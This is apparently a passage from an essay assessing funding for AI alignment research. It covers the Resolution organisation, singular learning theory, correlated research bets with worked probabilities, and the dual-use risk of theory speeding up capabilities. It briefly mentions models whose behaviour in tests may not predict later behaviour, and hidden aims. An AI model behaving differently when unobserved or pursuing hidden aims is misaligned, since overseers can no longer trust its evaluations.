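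Resolution hopes to reduce these problems by being large. Its founders argue that one large organisation is easier to fund than many small ones and can spread the cost of good security, which companies may require before sharing their best models. They concede that this could disadvantage smaller groups. The grant includes a small budget for regranting, partly to pay for good alignment research elsewhere. If most of the money still goes through one organisation, however, its directors will decide much of what the field tries.

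### Programmes that fail together

The founders also say that safety research in the AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical. They are claiming that the bets are correlated, which greatly affects the numbers.

Suppose a funder already supports ten empirical projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of producing an adequate safety method, and one success is enough. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. An eleventh project of the same kind would add 0.85 percentage points, while a theoretical project with a 5 per cent chance would add only 0.14.

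Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, for example that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour afterwards. The assumption has a 40 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 75 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40 per cent. An eleventh project that depends on the same assumption adds almost nothing, while the theoretical project adds 3 percentage points if it doesn't rely on the assumption.

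A funder can back theory while believing that any given theoretical project will probably fail. Kidd reasons similarly. Judging each program on its own, he prefers MATS's mix of about half basic and half applied research. But given the research already under way in AI companies, he thinks PIBBSS's concentration on neglected basic research makes sense.

This argument applies less clearly to SLT. SLT researchers share their own assumption, that training behaves roughly like Bayesian learning, and they too use experiments on current models to justify conclusions about later ones. The case for diversification is stronger for projects that rely on neither, such as proofs about debate between AI systems, so diversifying could lead Resolution to spend less of its grant on SLT.

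### Speeding up AI

Research on how networks learn could also help people build more powerful ones. In the worked example, that would bring the deadline closer for every programme, including those not involved in the research. Losing one year reduces the combined value of S and M by about 4 per cent if the deadline is ten years away, and by about a quarter if it is three years away.

The 2023 proposal acknowledged the danger. It described the risk as low for the first year, expressed less confidence about the longer term, and declined to describe how it could happen. It also included plans for a confidential assessment of the risk. Hoogland's final report covers the project's research aims but doesn't mention the assessment. Because the assessment was meant to be confidential, it may still have been carried out, but outside funders have no findings to weigh.

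When Murfet discussed the question with Filan in 2024, Filan suggested asking which kind of progress is waiting for a theoretical breakthrough.

| | AI capabilities need new theory | AI capabilities don't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Compare how much theory would speed up each | Strong case for theory |
| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Strong case against theory | Compare how much theory would speed up each |

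Murfet placed the world in the top right. He said progress in capabilities had needed essentially no theory, while alignment had so far gained little from experiments. He thought deep learning succeeded because large learning machines are, in some sense, easy to get working, so people who had made them work might underestimate alignment, which could be a different kind of problem. He also thought it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have averted it.

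He acknowledged that he had no systematic way to weigh the two effects, and that the benefits of theory can arrive unevenly, since one breakthrough may suddenly explain many experiments. He would have to reconsider the trade-off if AI progress stalled and seemed to need theory to restart. He would also value theory less if the companies' experiments were solving core alignment problems while capabilities were stuck.

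Since then, automated searches by Chen and colleagues have shown that experiments can reduce known faults in small models. This moves the current situation somewhat down the table, although hidden aims and untested situations remain problems. AI progress has not stalled, so we are still in the right-hand column, where theory can speed up progress by making training cheaper, as μP does. On balance, the evidence still favours Murfet's position, but less clearly than when he gave the interview.

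The risk also differs between SLT's methods. An estimate of λ gives a developer little help in building a stronger model, but the data methods are easier to misuse. A developer could in principle apply the calculation behind the reward-model experiment to a test of hacking or chemistry instead. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing each result for dual use.
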